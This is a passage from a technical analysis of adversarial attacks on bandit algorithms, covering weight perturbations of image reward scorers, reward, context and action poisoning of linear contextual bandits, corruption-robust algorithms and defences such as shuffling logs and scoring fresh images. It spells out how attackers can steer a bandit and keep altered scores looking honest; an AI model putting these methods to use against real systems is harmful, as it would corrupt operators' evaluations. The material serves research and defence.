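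Approximation error, which Hosseini and colleagues imply is the cause, explains the failures in narrow networks better than a shortage of weights does. With 100 features, a network of 100 neurons already has 10,100 weights, far more than the number of rounds, so a shortage is probably not the cause. The failures also suggest that Hosseini and colleagues scored the samples with the altered network itself, because every inequality in the programme would have held under the linear approximation.

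The perfect score above 750 neurons is harder to explain. An error of 1/750 is more than a thousand times the margin in the printed pseudocode, so some of the tightest comparisons should be reversed. OSA has only a handful of those in 100 rounds, so a few reversals would leave the ASR high but below 100%. The code may use a wider margin than the pseudocode, or the ASR calculation may miss the reversals.

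### Two public scorers and a random one

For the test on real images, five generators (Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky 3 and Openjourney) together produced 500 images for each of the 30 prompts. Hosseini and colleagues attacked two scorers: LAION's aesthetic predictor, which rates how attractive an image is, and ImageReward, which rates how well an image matches its prompt. Both models are large, so the researchers froze all but a small subset of the weights.

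The 80% chance of an ASR between 90% and 100%, mentioned earlier, comes from the OSA attack on these two scorers. If 80% is the share of the 30 prompts with an ASR in that range, it represents about 24 prompts. With 30 prompts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

With only five arms, an ASR of 90% may also overstate the attack's effect. If ASR is the share of rounds in which the bandit doesn't choose the best arm, a bandit that splits its rounds evenly among five generators has an ASR of 80% without any attack. UCB splits its rounds almost evenly when the differences between scores are small compared with its exploration bonus. The ASR should therefore be compared with that of an unattacked run on the same prompt.

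In one example, UCB with the original aesthetic predictor consistently chose Stable Diffusion 3, which had the highest aesthetic scores. After the OSA attack, it favoured Openjourney. This is clearer evidence than the ASR distribution because the attack replaced a strong existing preference. It doesn't show that the attacker could have made UCB favour whichever generator they wanted, since OSA promotes the current runner-up arm.

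The two scorers test the linear approximation to different degrees. The predictor that Hosseini and colleagues cite dates from 2021 and appears to be LAION's first one, which is a linear layer on top of CLIP. If the altered weights belonged to that layer, the score was exactly linear in them and the test gives no evidence about neural networks. If they were inside CLIP, the test did depend on the approximation. ImageReward is the harder case because neither Jacot and colleagues' theorem nor Liu and colleagues' covers its attention layers, so success there is an empirical finding about whichever weights the researchers changed.

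They also attacked a network with random weights, freezing most of it except one hidden layer. Its ASR distribution closely matched those of the two trained scorers. This suggests that the weakness doesn't depend on what a scorer has learned, and random weights are the case the theory describes best. But nothing trains a random network to separate the generators clearly. If its scores differ little between generators, the ASR would be near 80% even without an attack, and reversing the order would be easy.

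### Missing measurements

Hosseini and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptibly small, but for the real scorers they report neither the norm of δ nor which weights they altered. The norm of δ should be compared with that of the altered weights, because including the frozen ones can make any change look tiny. If an attacker doubles 1,000 weights in a model with 100 million weights of similar size, δ has the same norm as those 1,000 weights had originally, but only 0.3% of the norm of all the weights.

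They also do not report how the altered scorers rate other images. In the linear calculations, a δ fitted to a few noisy images hardly changed the scores of new ones, but real generators might behave differently. If Openjourney's pictures have a recognisable style, their average gradient may differ from that of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures by much more than the sampling noise, and the same δ could then favour Openjourney on new images too. Such an attack would do more damage, but anyone who compared the scores with those of a clean copy of the scorer would notice it more easily.

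The description of the test suggests that the researchers computed a separate δ for each prompt. A studio would more likely run one downloaded scorer on many prompts, so one δ would have to meet the conditions for all of them. That generally requires a longer δ, which increases the approximation error.

Other researchers could measure all of this with the public code, but no independent group appears to have published a replication. The 2026 attacks in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and *Beyond Reward Suppression* do not settle the question, because they corrupt data rather than edit a scorer's weights.

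## How dimension matters when the bandit learns the weights itself

In a linear contextual bandit such as LinUCB, an attacker can move the learned weights only by changing the data. Extra features can make this easier or harder, depending on what the attacker changes and how much data the bandit has.

### How a changed reward moves the estimated weights

LinUCB estimates its weights by ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty λ that keeps the weights short. For one arm, let each row of the matrix X be a past context and let y list the rewards. The estimate is

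ŵ = V⁻¹Xᵀy, where V = XᵀX + λI.

For a new context x, LinUCB gives the arm the score

x·ŵ + α√(xᵀV⁻¹x),

where α sets the amount of exploration. The second term is the bonus, which depends on the past contexts but not on the rewards.

If an attacker adds a list of changes c to the stored rewards, the estimate ŵ changes by V⁻¹Xᵀc. Suppose an arm has one feature, past contexts with values 1 and 2, rewards 0.5 and 1.1, and λ = 1. Then V is 6 and ŵ is 2.7/6, or 0.45. Adding 0.6 to the second reward raises ŵ to 0.65. Adding it to the first raises ŵ only to 0.55, because the larger context has more influence on the fit.

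At a particular context x*, the predicted reward changes by p·c, where p = XV⁻¹x*. This has the same form as δ·D in the weight attack. To move the prediction by s, the shortest c is parallel to p and has norm s/‖p‖.

More features can raise or lower this norm. Suppose an arm has 200 past contexts of length 1 in random directions, and λ = 1. Raising the prediction at a new random context by 1 takes changes of norm 4.6 with 10 features, 2.2 with 100 and 4.6 with 1,000. Up to about 100 features, the past contexts spread over more directions, so each reward has more influence on predictions in its context's direction. Beyond that, hardly any past context resembles the new one, and the penalty keeps the prediction near zero.

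### Changing logged rewards for one kind of user

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) turns this calculation into an attack on a news website that updates its bandit overnight. The attacker picks a target context, such as a type of reader, and a target article, then edits the stored rewards so that the article has the highest LinUCB score for that reader by at least a small margin. As in Liu and Shroff's attack on ordinary bandits, the smallest changes come from a quadratic programme with K−1 inequalities, but each inequality now applies to a single context.

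Ma and colleagues proved that the attack fails for a target context exactly when some rival arm meets two conditions. The target context must be at right angles to every past context of both the target arm and the rival, and the target arm's bonus must be smaller than the rival's bonus plus the margin. The first condition makes both arms' predictions zero whatever the rewards are, so the choice between them depends only on the bonuses, which the attacker can't change. If both arms use the same α, their bonuses at such a context are equal, so the second condition holds.

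A larger log usually removes these exceptions because its past contexts cover every direction. More data therefore lets an attacker target more contexts, although each attack needs a larger total change once every direction is well covered.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on simulated data with five arms, 10 features and 1,000 past contexts. The bandit was OFUL, a version of LinUCB that takes α from a proven confidence bound. In each of 100 trials, they targeted the arm with the lowest score, and every attack succeeded. In the median trial, the norm of the changes was 0.26 times the norm of the original rewards.

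In one trial, the attack changed the scores as follows.

| Arm | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 2 (target) | 0.097 | 0.605 |
| 3 | 0.959 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 5 | 0.818 | 0.604 |

The programme raised the target arm and lowered the two leading arms until they nearly met. With about 200 past contexts per arm, the formula s/‖p‖ gives changes of norm 3.0 for these three shifts. The original rewards have a norm of about 10.5, so the ratio of the changes to the original rewards is 0.29, close to the reported median.

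The ratio compares norms, not numbers of rewards, though Ma and colleagues interpret the median as meaning that the attacker manipulates about 26% of the rewards. The shortest c slightly changes almost every reward of the affected arms, which is about 600 of the 1,000 rewards in this trial.

The share of rewards is easier to interpret in their test on click records from Yahoo's front page, where each reward is 0 or 1. They used 20 articles, 8,000 past visits and six features per visitor. To keep the programme convex, they let the altered rewards take any value between 0 and 1, then rounded them using the best of 10,000 thresholds.

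| Target visitor | Rewards flipped | Test visits where the chosen article changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 82 (1.0%) | 53.9% |
| Middle | 9 (0.1%) | 7.5% |
| Least frequent | 19 (0.2%) | 50.4% |

All three attacks succeeded, and every flip turned a non-click on the target article into a click. Two of the attacks also changed the article shown in about half of all test visits, which a website might notice.

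These side effects shrink in high dimension. In simulations with five arms, Ma and colleagues found that the median share of affected contexts fell from 43.5% to 9.0% and then 3.5% as they increased the number of features. When past contexts are spread evenly over all directions, the shortest c moves the estimated weights almost exactly along x*. The prediction at another context x therefore moves by only x·x* times as much as the prediction at x*. For random contexts of length 1 with d features, that factor is typically 1/√d, or about 0.32 with 10 features and 0.03 with 1,000. For the same reason, a δ fitted to logged images barely changes the scores of new ones.

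### Altering rewards, contexts and actions during the run

Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, considered an attacker who sits between the website and its users for the whole run. When the bandit picks an arm other than the target, the attacker replaces the reward with zero-mean noise. Because true rewards are always positive in their setting, the target then appears best in every context. Any algorithm whose average regret per round tends to zero will therefore pick the target in nearly every round.

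The attacker has to intervene in every round in which the bandit explores another arm. For LinUCB, Garcelon and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of such rounds that grows as (d log T)². With more features, the bandit has more weights to estimate and so explores more, which suggests that this attack requires more intervention in higher dimensions. But an upper bound does not prove that the required intervention grows that fast.

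Four algorithms ran for a million rounds each. On synthetic problems, the attack made every algorithm pull the target in more than 97.8% of rounds on average. On the Jester joke ratings and MovieLens film ratings, the average was above 94%, and the worst case was 77%.

An attacker who can't change rewards may be able to change contexts. When LinUCB is about to pick an unwanted arm, the attacker multiplies the context by a factor such as 4, while the reward still comes from the original context. An arm that pays 0.6 at a context of 1 then appears to pay 0.6 at a context of 4, so the regression estimates a weight near 0.15. The multiplication doesn't change which arm LinUCB picks in that round, because the predictions and bonuses all grow by the same factor, but it corrupts the weights the bandit learns. Garcelon and colleagues' bound on the total size of the context changes grows as (d log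 T)³, provided the original contexts are short enough.

In their tests, 30% of the arms were acceptable to the attacker. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the bandit pulled one of these arms.

| Algorithm | Data | No attack | Context attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | Synthetic | 28.9 | 98.6 |
| LinUCB | Jester | 26.6 | 98.4 |
| LinUCB | MovieLens | 31.1 | 99.6 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | Synthetic | 27.2 | 30.9 |
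| Linear Thompson sampling | Jester | 26.1 | 97.3 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | MovieLens | 33.2 | 98.8 |

Random exploration resisted the attack on synthetic data but not on real ratings, so it is not a dependable defence.

A weaker attacker controls the context of only one user, for example through malware on that user's computer. For each arm, LinUCB keeps a confidence set of plausible weight vectors. Some change to the context can make LinUCB pick the target arm exactly when the target's confidence set contains a vector outside the convex hull of the other arms' sets. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of points in those sets.

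Suppose two arms have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target arm has weights (0.5, 0.5). The target's predicted reward is always the average of the other two, so in every context at least one of them has a predicted reward at least as high as the target's. This obstacle tends to disappear in high dimension. If there are at most d+1 arms in dimension d and their weight vectors are in general position, no vector lies in the convex hull of the others. Then, when the confidence sets are small, each arm is favoured in some context, although reaching that context may take a large change.

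Finding the smallest change is a non-convex problem. Garcelon and colleagues' full method succeeded against LinUCB 88.3% of the time on synthetic data and more than 99.9% of the time on the Jester and MovieLens rating datasets. A convex approximation succeeded 13.8% of the time on synthetic data, 97.8% on Jester and 4.1% on MovieLens. Garcelon and colleagues attribute the high rate on Jester to how few of its weight vectors lie inside the hull of the others, 5% compared with 8% for MovieLens and 20% for the synthetic data. The difference between Jester and MovieLens seems too small to explain such different results.

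In action poisoning, the attacker swaps the chosen arm for another before the environment responds, and the bandit attributes the reward to the arm it chose. Liu and Lai showed in *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) that an attacker can make LinUCB pick a target arm in all but about log³ T of T rounds, using about log³ T swaps. The target must not be the worst arm in any context, because the attacker can only deliver rewards that some real arm would produce.

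Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, let the attacker learn as well, and target bandits that predict rewards with neural networks. Their attacker sees the contexts and the chosen arms but not the rewards, and trains a model to imitate the bandit. The attacker then uses a second bandit to balance the strength of each change against the risk of detection. They report that the attacked bandit incurs 2.8 times as much regret as under earlier attacks. High dimension hinders this attacker because 100 raw features degrade the statistical model that guides the second bandit, so they compress each context to five features.

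### Arms that share one set of weights

In the work by Ma and Garcelon, each arm has its own weights, so a false reward for one arm doesn't change the estimates for the others. In many linear bandits, all arms share one weight vector and differ only in their features. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) found in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that this sharing can make it impossible for an attacker to get the bandit to pick the target in nearly every round with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than T.

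Their example has two features and true weights (1, 1).

| Arm | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Third | (−1, 2) | 1 |

If the attack worked, the bandit would pick the target in almost every round and learn from mostly unaltered rewards that the second weight is 1. With an estimate of u for the first weight, it would predict 2 + u for the second arm and 2 − u for the third. Whatever u is, at least one of these is 2 or more, so the target can't keep the highest predicted reward.

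Without the third arm, the attack is easy. The attacker gives the bandit rewards for the second arm that match the weights (−2, 1). These weights predict a reward of 0 for that arm and still predict 1 for the target.

Wang and colleagues proved a general test for whether an attacker can steer the bandit to a target arm with only a small total change to the rewards. Such an attack exists exactly when some weight vector within the allowed length leaves the target's reward unchanged and gives every other arm a lower reward. The attacker can then leave the target's rewards alone and alter only those of the other arms, which the bandit soon stops picking. If no such vector exists, LinUCB itself resists every attack of this kind on that target.

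One extra feature can remove this protection. For example, the second and third arms could have a third feature equal to 1, while the target's is 0. If the true weight of this feature is 0, the true rewards stay the same. But the weights (0, 1, −2) now give the target a predicted reward of 1 and both rivals 0, so an attack can succeed with little manipulation.

If the arms' feature vectors are linearly independent, the attacker can choose a separate reward for every arm and find weights that fit. Every target is then attackable, leaving aside the limit on length. Linear independence requires at least as many features as arms. Ordinary bandits without features are a special case, because each arm effectively has its own feature. The repaired feasibility argument for the fixed reward model used the same algebra, but it needed independent images, whose number grows with the horizon, while the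 requirement here depends on the number of arms.

### How much damage a given amount of corruption can do

Other researchers study the problem from the learner's side. They limit the total amount by which an adversary can change the rewards, called the corruption level C, and ask how much regret even the best algorithm must have.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, define C as the sum over all rounds of |cₜ|, where cₜ is the change to the reward the learner receives in round t. The adversary chooses cₜ after seeing which arm the learner picked. When the learner knows C, their algorithm's regret is at most of the order of

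d√T + dC,

up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm is a version of OFUL that gives less weight to rewards from unfamiliar contexts, since those are the rewards an adversary most wants to change. If ten past contexts of length 1 all point in the same direction and λ is 1, changing one reward by 1 moves the estimate by 1/11, compared with 1/100 if there are 99 such contexts.

The factor d comes from a short calculation. Let the width of a context be √(xᵀV⁻¹x), with V computed from the weighted data. The algorithm gives a context full weight if its width is below a threshold τ, and otherwise reduces its weight to τ divided by the width. Leaving out constants and logarithms:

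- The learner's uncertainty about the weights is √d from ordinary noise, plus at most τC from corruption.
- The widths of all the contexts with full weight add up to at most √(dT), and those of the others to at most d/τ.
- The regret is at most the uncertainty times the total width.

Setting τ to √d/C makes both parts of the uncertainty equal to √d. The regret is then the sum of √d × √(dT) = d√T and √d × d/τ = dC. He et al. compare this with the more obvious remedy of adding C to the confidence bound, which produces a term that grows as C√T.

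Earlier lower bounds show that no algorithm can do better on either term, apart from logarithmic factors. A simple example shows why the dC term is unavoidable. Suppose each of 100 arms has its own feature, so d is 100. One arm gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An adversary with C = 50 cancels the good arm's reward whenever the learner picks it. All the arms look alike until the learner has picked the good one 50 times, so it may have to pick every arm about 50 times. That takes about 5,000 rounds, or dC.

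If the learner doesn't know C, it can run He and colleagues' algorithm with C set to √T. Its regret then stays of order d√T as long as the true C is at most √T. He and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with the best possible regret on uncorrupted data can suffer regret proportional to T once C reaches the order of √T. Over 10,000 rounds, that is a total change on the order of 100, or 0.01 per round on average.

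The result depends on whether the adversary sees the chosen arm before setting the size of the change. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) calls an adversary who does strong and one who does not weak. The paper shows that this distinction is equivalent to measuring the corruption in two ways. In both, the adversary plans a change for every arm before the learner chooses. The strong measure, C, adds up only the changes to the arms the learner picks. The weak measure, C∞, adds up the largest planned change in each round.

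The table shows four of the measures in their survey for two cases, each with a million rounds. In the first, every arm's reward is off by 0.0001 in every round. In the second, the adversary is ready to cut one arm's reward by 1 in every round, but the learner picks that arm only 100 times.

| Measure | Tiny error everywhere | One arm cut by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C: sum of changes to the chosen arms | 100 | 100 |
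| C∞: sum of the largest planned changes | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| √(T × sum of squared changes to the chosen arms) | 100 | 10,000 |
| T × largest planned change in any round | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Two papers that both bound regret in terms of "the corruption level" may therefore be describing very different adversaries.

For a fixed set of arms, Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that regret grows at most on the order of d√T + dC under the strong measure and d√T + √d·C∞ under the weak one. Lower bounds match both. With 25 features, the corruption term in the first column is 2,500 under the strong measure and 500 under the weak one. In the second column, only the strong measure gives a useful bound.

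To get the better dependence on dimension, the learner must randomise. In the example with 100 arms, a weak adversary who can't predict the next choice has to plan the cancellation in every round, so a C∞ of 50 runs out after 50 rounds. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can work out when it will pick the good arm and plan a change only for those rounds. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that every deterministic algorithm can suffer regret of order dC∞. In each phase, their own algorithm draws arms at random from a distribution chosen to cover the remaining arms' features well, then eliminates the arms that look clearly worse.

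Standard algorithms do less well. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) showed that a straightforward extension of OFUL can have regret of order √(CT) over T rounds, even if the adversary corrupts at most C of them. With 100 corrupted rounds in a million, √(CT) is 10,000.

### Small errors in the linear model

A linear bandit can also go wrong without an adversary if the true rewards are not quite linear in the features. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) first gave a lower bound for this case, showing that when every arm's average reward is within ε of a linear function, the loss can be about ε√d per round.

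*Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) restates the bound and its construction. In high dimension, there is room for many vectors that are almost at right angles. With d features, one can choose m arms of length 1 such that no two have a dot product above √(8 log m/(d−1)). Pick one arm as the good one and let the weights point along its features, with length

h = ε√((d−1)/(8 log m)).

The linear function assigns a reward of h to the good arm and at most ε in absolute value to every other arm. Suppose the true rewards are h for the good arm and 0 for the rest. These rewards are within ε of the linear function, but the learner can't use the rewards of the other arms to locate the good one. It has to try the arms one by one, losing h on each wrong try. The restated bound on regret is h × min(T, m−1)/4, so regret stops growing once the learner has had time to try every arm.

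Solving the formula for the error shows that an error of g√(8 log m/(d−1)) is enough to hide an arm with a lead of g. For 1,000 arms and a lead of 0.1, that error is 0.024 with 1,001 features and 0.0074 with 10,001. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) proves that errors of order g/√d, up to logarithms, are enough to stop a learner from using the linear structure efficiently. On long runs, an ordinary bandit algorithm that ignores the features matches the paper's lower bound.

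*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that an error in a single arm can also be enough. Any algorithm with the optimal d√T regret on linear problems must have regret proportional to T on some problem where only one arm deviates from the linear model. With about √T arms, such an algorithm must play some poor arm only a few times to keep its regret low on linear problems. If that arm's reward is actually high, the algorithm is unlikely to detect it. The deviation here is large, unlike the small errors in the other results.

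The factor √d has a matching upper bound. Errors of at most ε in every round amount to a weak corruption of C∞ = εT, so Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues' bound gives √d·εT. The algorithm of He and colleagues gives d·εT, and in 2022 they left open whether it could achieve √d.

Recent work looks for conditions that reduce the harm from misspecification. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) shows that regret need not grow in proportion to T when the error on each arm is proportional to how far that arm falls short of the best. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) widens the learner's confidence bounds by √d times a known limit on the error to protect against it. It also proves that a learner without such a limit gains nothing from the linear structure. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) concludes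 that the √d factor is a worst case. When the learner uses data collected in advance, suitable structure in the features makes the factor logarithmic or polylogarithmic.

### The weight attack measured as corruption

The hidden-arm construction and the weight attack both work because high dimension leaves room for nearly perpendicular vectors, and both give a rate of g/√d. However, the small quantity in the hidden-arm problem is the error in each reward, while in the weight attack it is the change to the weights. The resulting changes to the scores that decide the attack's outcome are not small.

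In the earlier comparison between generators A and B, with five images each and a gap of 1, suppose there are 1,000 features. A δ of norm 0.050 then lowers each of A's scores by about 0.5 and raises each of B's by about 0.5. Over ten images, these changes add up to a corruption level of about 5, in the units the corruption bounds use. With 10,000 features, the norm of δ falls to 0.016, but the corruption level is still about 5 because the two running means still have to move by a total of 1.

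Against UCB, extra features reduce C only down to a limit. In the two-arm run of 1,000 rounds, the attacker lowers the score of A's one image by about 4.6. With 1,000 features, the same δ also shifts each of B's 999 scores up or down by about 0.12 on average, so C is about 120. With 100,000 features, the shifts in B's scores shrink tenfold and C falls to about 16. C can't fall below about 4.6, the amount by which a reward attacker would have to change A's score.

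If a contextual learner observed the features used by an altered linear scorer, its rewards would be exactly linear in those features, with weights w + δ, and its regression would learn those weights. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the arm that looks best under w + δ has a true reward at most 2‖δ‖ below that of the best arm. Making this learner settle on an arm that is worse by g therefore requires a δ of norm at least g/2, regardless of the number of features. The √d amplification does not arise here because it comes from errors that no choice of weights can fit.

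## Defences and detection

A δ fitted to particular images loses most of its effect when the bandit runs on different ones. The simplest defences change the images or their order. Others limit the influence of corrupted scores or check the reward model.

### Shuffling the logged data

Hosseini and colleagues propose shuffling part of the logged data before running the bandit, which they call a partial defence. They tested it on a linear reward model and show the attack success rate (ASR) only in plots. They report that shuffling the first T/4 of the data significantly lowers the ASR for every attack design, that shuffling T/2 is enough to mitigate the attack significantly, and that shuffling 3T/4 lowers the ASR further than T/4. In their random-noise experiment, the ASR was about 25% without any attack, so even a perfect defence would not bring it to zero.

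Shuffling works by changing which images enter each running mean. In explore-then-commit with five images per arm, 1,000 features and a gap of 1, a δ of norm 0.050 moves the two running means by a total of 1. This puts B level with A, and a slightly larger δ makes B win. If the studio shuffles the first s images in each folder after the attacker has fixed δ, an average of 25/s of the five images per arm used to fit δ remain among the first five. The paper does not say whether T/4 counts images in each folder or in the whole log. The table uses T = 100 and assumes each folder.

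| Images shuffled per folder | Fitted images still used, per arm | Remaining shift | How often B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | Always |
| 25 (T/4) | 1 | 0.20 | 11% |
| 50 (T/2) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 75 (3T/4) | 0.33 | 0.07 | 7% |

Without an attack, B wins by luck about 6% of the time, so shuffling 25 images removes most of the damage. Shuffling doesn't protect a studio that holds exactly five images per generator, because reordering a fixed set can't change its average.

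Against UCB, the attack depends even more on a single image. In the two-arm run of 1,000 rounds, δ keeps UCB away from A by lowering the score of A's first image from 1 to about −3.6. If the studio shuffles the first 25 images in A's folder, that image stays first only 4% of the time. The rest of the time, UCB starts with an image that δ hardly affects.

The altered image may still turn up later. If it comes second, A's running mean falls to about −1.3, and UCB returns to A after about 27 rounds. As more images arrive, the effect shrinks. A's mean after n images is about 1 − 4.6/n, so it exceeds B's mean of 0 from the fifth image onwards.

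Shuffling has almost no downside, because an honest run performs equally well on average in any order if the images are independent draws from each generator. But it only works if the studio chooses the order at random and keeps it secret until the attacker can no longer change the model. If the random seed is in public code, an attacker can simulate the shuffled run as easily as the original one.

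### Larger perturbations and fresh images

An attacker who expects a shuffle can fit δ to the average of all the images in each folder, which shuffling doesn't change. With 100 images per folder and 1,000 features, the expected ‖D‖² is 22, so making the two arms' average rewards equal requires a δ of norm 0.21. The bandit's first five images would then favour each arm about half the time. To make B win reliably, the attacker has to put B clearly ahead, for instance by turning A's lead of 1 into a deficit of 1.

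The next table compares three perturbations against a bandit that commits after five images per arm. In the third column, the studio shuffles all 100 logged images in each folder. In the last column, it generates five new images from each model.

| What the attacker reverses | Norm of δ | B wins after a full shuffle | B wins on fresh images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order on the first five images | 0.050 | 7% | 6% |
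| The averages over all 100 images, to a deficit of 1 | 0.43 | 94% | 10% |
| The true means, to a deficit of 1 | 1.41 | 94% | 94% |

The second attack fails on fresh images because its δ fits the noise in the logged images. The third attack works despite both defences, but its δ is longer than the weight vector w and turns w into B's mean feature vector. This amounts to replacing the reward model rather than making a small change to it.

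Hosseini and colleagues show that shuffling disrupts perturbations fitted to the original order, but they do not report testing it against an attacker who anticipates the shuffle.

Generating new images takes more computation than shuffling, but the studio could keep using the log for its experiments and generate new images only to confirm the winner. Under the same assumptions, ten new images from each generator would rank the better one first almost 99% of the time. If the gap between the generators were a tenth as large, the studio would need 1,000 from each for the same confidence. This check also requires prompts and seeds that the attacker can't guess.

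### Two bandit algorithms built to tolerate corruption

Hosseini and colleagues also attacked two algorithms designed for corrupted rewards, using 1,000 features and three or five arms. They report an attack success rate of 100% in both cases.

| Algorithm | Horizon | Reported setting | Norm of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast–Slow | 1,000 | Corruption parameter 0.5 | About 0.3 |
| ε-contamination UCB | 100 and 1,000 | ε = 0.15, α = 0.1, σ = 1 | About 0.2 |

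The second algorithm comes from Niss and Tewari's *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019). They wanted bandits that could learn from human ratings when some raters are careless. At any time, their adversary may have replaced at most a fraction ε of each arm's rewards, with any values it chooses. In the version that Hosseini and colleagues attacked, the learner drops the lowest and highest fraction α of an arm's rewards, averages the rest and adds an exploration bonus.

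The weight attack violates this method's assumptions. With ε = 0.15, the method assumes that the adversary can't alter any of an arm's first six rewards, because one altered reward in six is already more than 15%. But the weight attack can succeed through its change to the score of the best arm's first image, and a learner with only one score for an arm can't trim it. δ also changes almost every other score, though usually by much less.

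The tested settings lie outside the guarantee as well. The theorem requires ε to be at most α, which 0.15 and 0.1 violate. It also requires α to be at most

g / (4(g + 4σ√(6 log T))),

where g is the smallest score gap and σ measures the noise. With g = 1 and σ = 1, the limit is 1.1% for 100 rounds and 0.9% for 1,000. Niss and Tewari call this constraint quite strong and found that the algorithm still did well beyond it, in simulations with 5% and 10% contamination spread over the run. When they put the contamination at the start, every algorithm they tried did poorly, and they left that case open for short horizons. The weight attack on A's first image is a similar case. (It is also unclear what ε controlled in Hosseini and colleagues' test, because the algorithm takes α as its input, and ε describes the adversary.)

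The method makes the attack somewhat harder, mainly because its exploration bonus is 1.77 times as large as ordinary UCB's at these settings. With this bonus, the two-arm formula applied to A's single image gives a δ of norm 0.18 for 100 rounds and 0.23 for 1,000, compared with 0.12 and 0.145 for ordinary UCB. The reported norm of about 0.2 fits this estimate well, although the experiments had more arms and the paper does not give the distribution of its synthetic data.

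*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduces Fast–Slow, which runs two copies of an elimination algorithm. Each copy pulls its remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once that arm's confidence interval lies entirely below another's. The slow copy runs in a fraction 1/C of the rounds, where C is the corruption level the designer wants to tolerate, so on average it is exposed to at most one unit of corruption. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too.

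Hosseini and colleagues use a corruption parameter of 0.5, which may be the probability of running the slow copy. That probability is 1/C, so the algorithm would have been set to tolerate C = 2. The parameter can't be C itself, because the slow copy would then run with probability 2.

The attack causes far more corruption than this tolerance. A δ of norm 0.3 changes the score of a typical image by 0.24, even when the attacker did not fit δ to that image. Lykouris and colleagues measure corruption by adding up the largest change to any arm in each round. With three arms, that change averages about 0.4, which gives a total of about 400 over 1,000 rounds. Their theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Dividing the scores by 8 to fit most of them into that range still leaves a total of about 50, or 25 times the tolerance.

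Setting the tolerance higher would not be enough in a run this short. After the same rescaling, the score gap is 1/8. With three arms and 95% confidence, the widths in Lykouris and colleagues' theorem require about 3,350 images per arm before even the fast copy drops a competing arm. That takes about 10,000 rounds, ten times the tested horizon. Hosseini and colleagues presumably used narrower intervals or a different scale, but they report neither. They also do not explain how the attacker dealt with the random choice between the two copies, which determines where each image goes. The algorithm loses much of its protection if the attacker knows those choices in advance.

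These tests don't show that the algorithms' guarantees are wrong. General corruption bounds would not help much here either, because δ changes every score, so the corruption level grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The earlier estimate for UCB, with two arms and 1,000 rounds, was C = 120. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) cites a regret bound of order √(KT log K) + KC log T for ordinary bandits with a known C. If the hidden constant is 1, the corruption term alone is about 1,660, which is more than the 1,000 a bandit would lose by picking the worse arm in every round.

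*Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2022) proposes an algorithm that learns C during the run by choosing among candidate corruption levels. Its regret bound contains C multiplied by T to the power 3/4, so the bound is also uninformative when C grows in proportion to T.

### Altered scores that look honest

An attacker who edits individual rewards may leave inconsistencies, such as two nearly identical images with very different scores. The weight attack avoids these inconsistencies because it adds δ·x to every score. Wei and colleagues call corruption linearised when the change to each action's reward is the dot product of that action's features with one vector shared by all actions.

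Some algorithms have guarantees only for linearised corruption. Wei and colleagues note this restriction for a 2021 linear bandit algorithm, apparently the one in *Achieving Near Instance-Optimality and Minimax-Optimality in Stochastic and Adversarial Linear Bandits Simultaneously*. Linearised corruption is easier to analyse but harder to detect, because the altered scores are exactly those that an uncorrupted reward model with weights w + δ would produce.

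In the earlier example with three features, someone who has enough images and altered scores can fit a linear model and recover the altered weights, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), exactly. But they can't tell from the data that the first weight used to be 0.5, because a designer could have chosen either set of weights for good reasons.

High dimension weakens this kind of test further. With 100 images and 1,000 features, some weight vector usually fits any list of scores exactly, so checking for a linear fit would not catch even an attacker who edited the scores one by one. Detection therefore needs outside information, such as the original weights, trusted scores for some images or knowledge of how scores normally vary.

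### Whether the change is imperceptible

A small change to the reward model's weights can change a score greatly. A studio is more likely to look at scores than at weights, so it might notice the perturbations that Hosseini and colleagues call imperceptible.

In the two-arm UCB run, δ is 14.5% as long as w but lowers the score of A's first image by 4.6 standard deviations. The unaltered model would score an image from A that low about once in 470,000 images. The bandit can't detect the anomaly because it has only one score for A, but the studio can by scoring the rest of A's folder with the altered model. Those images average about 1, so the first one stands out at −3.6.

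Scoring the whole folder also identifies the right winner. With 100 images in each folder, the altered one lowers A's average by only 0.046. The attacker could respond by fitting δ to all the logged images, but at that folder size δ would need a norm of at least 0.21.

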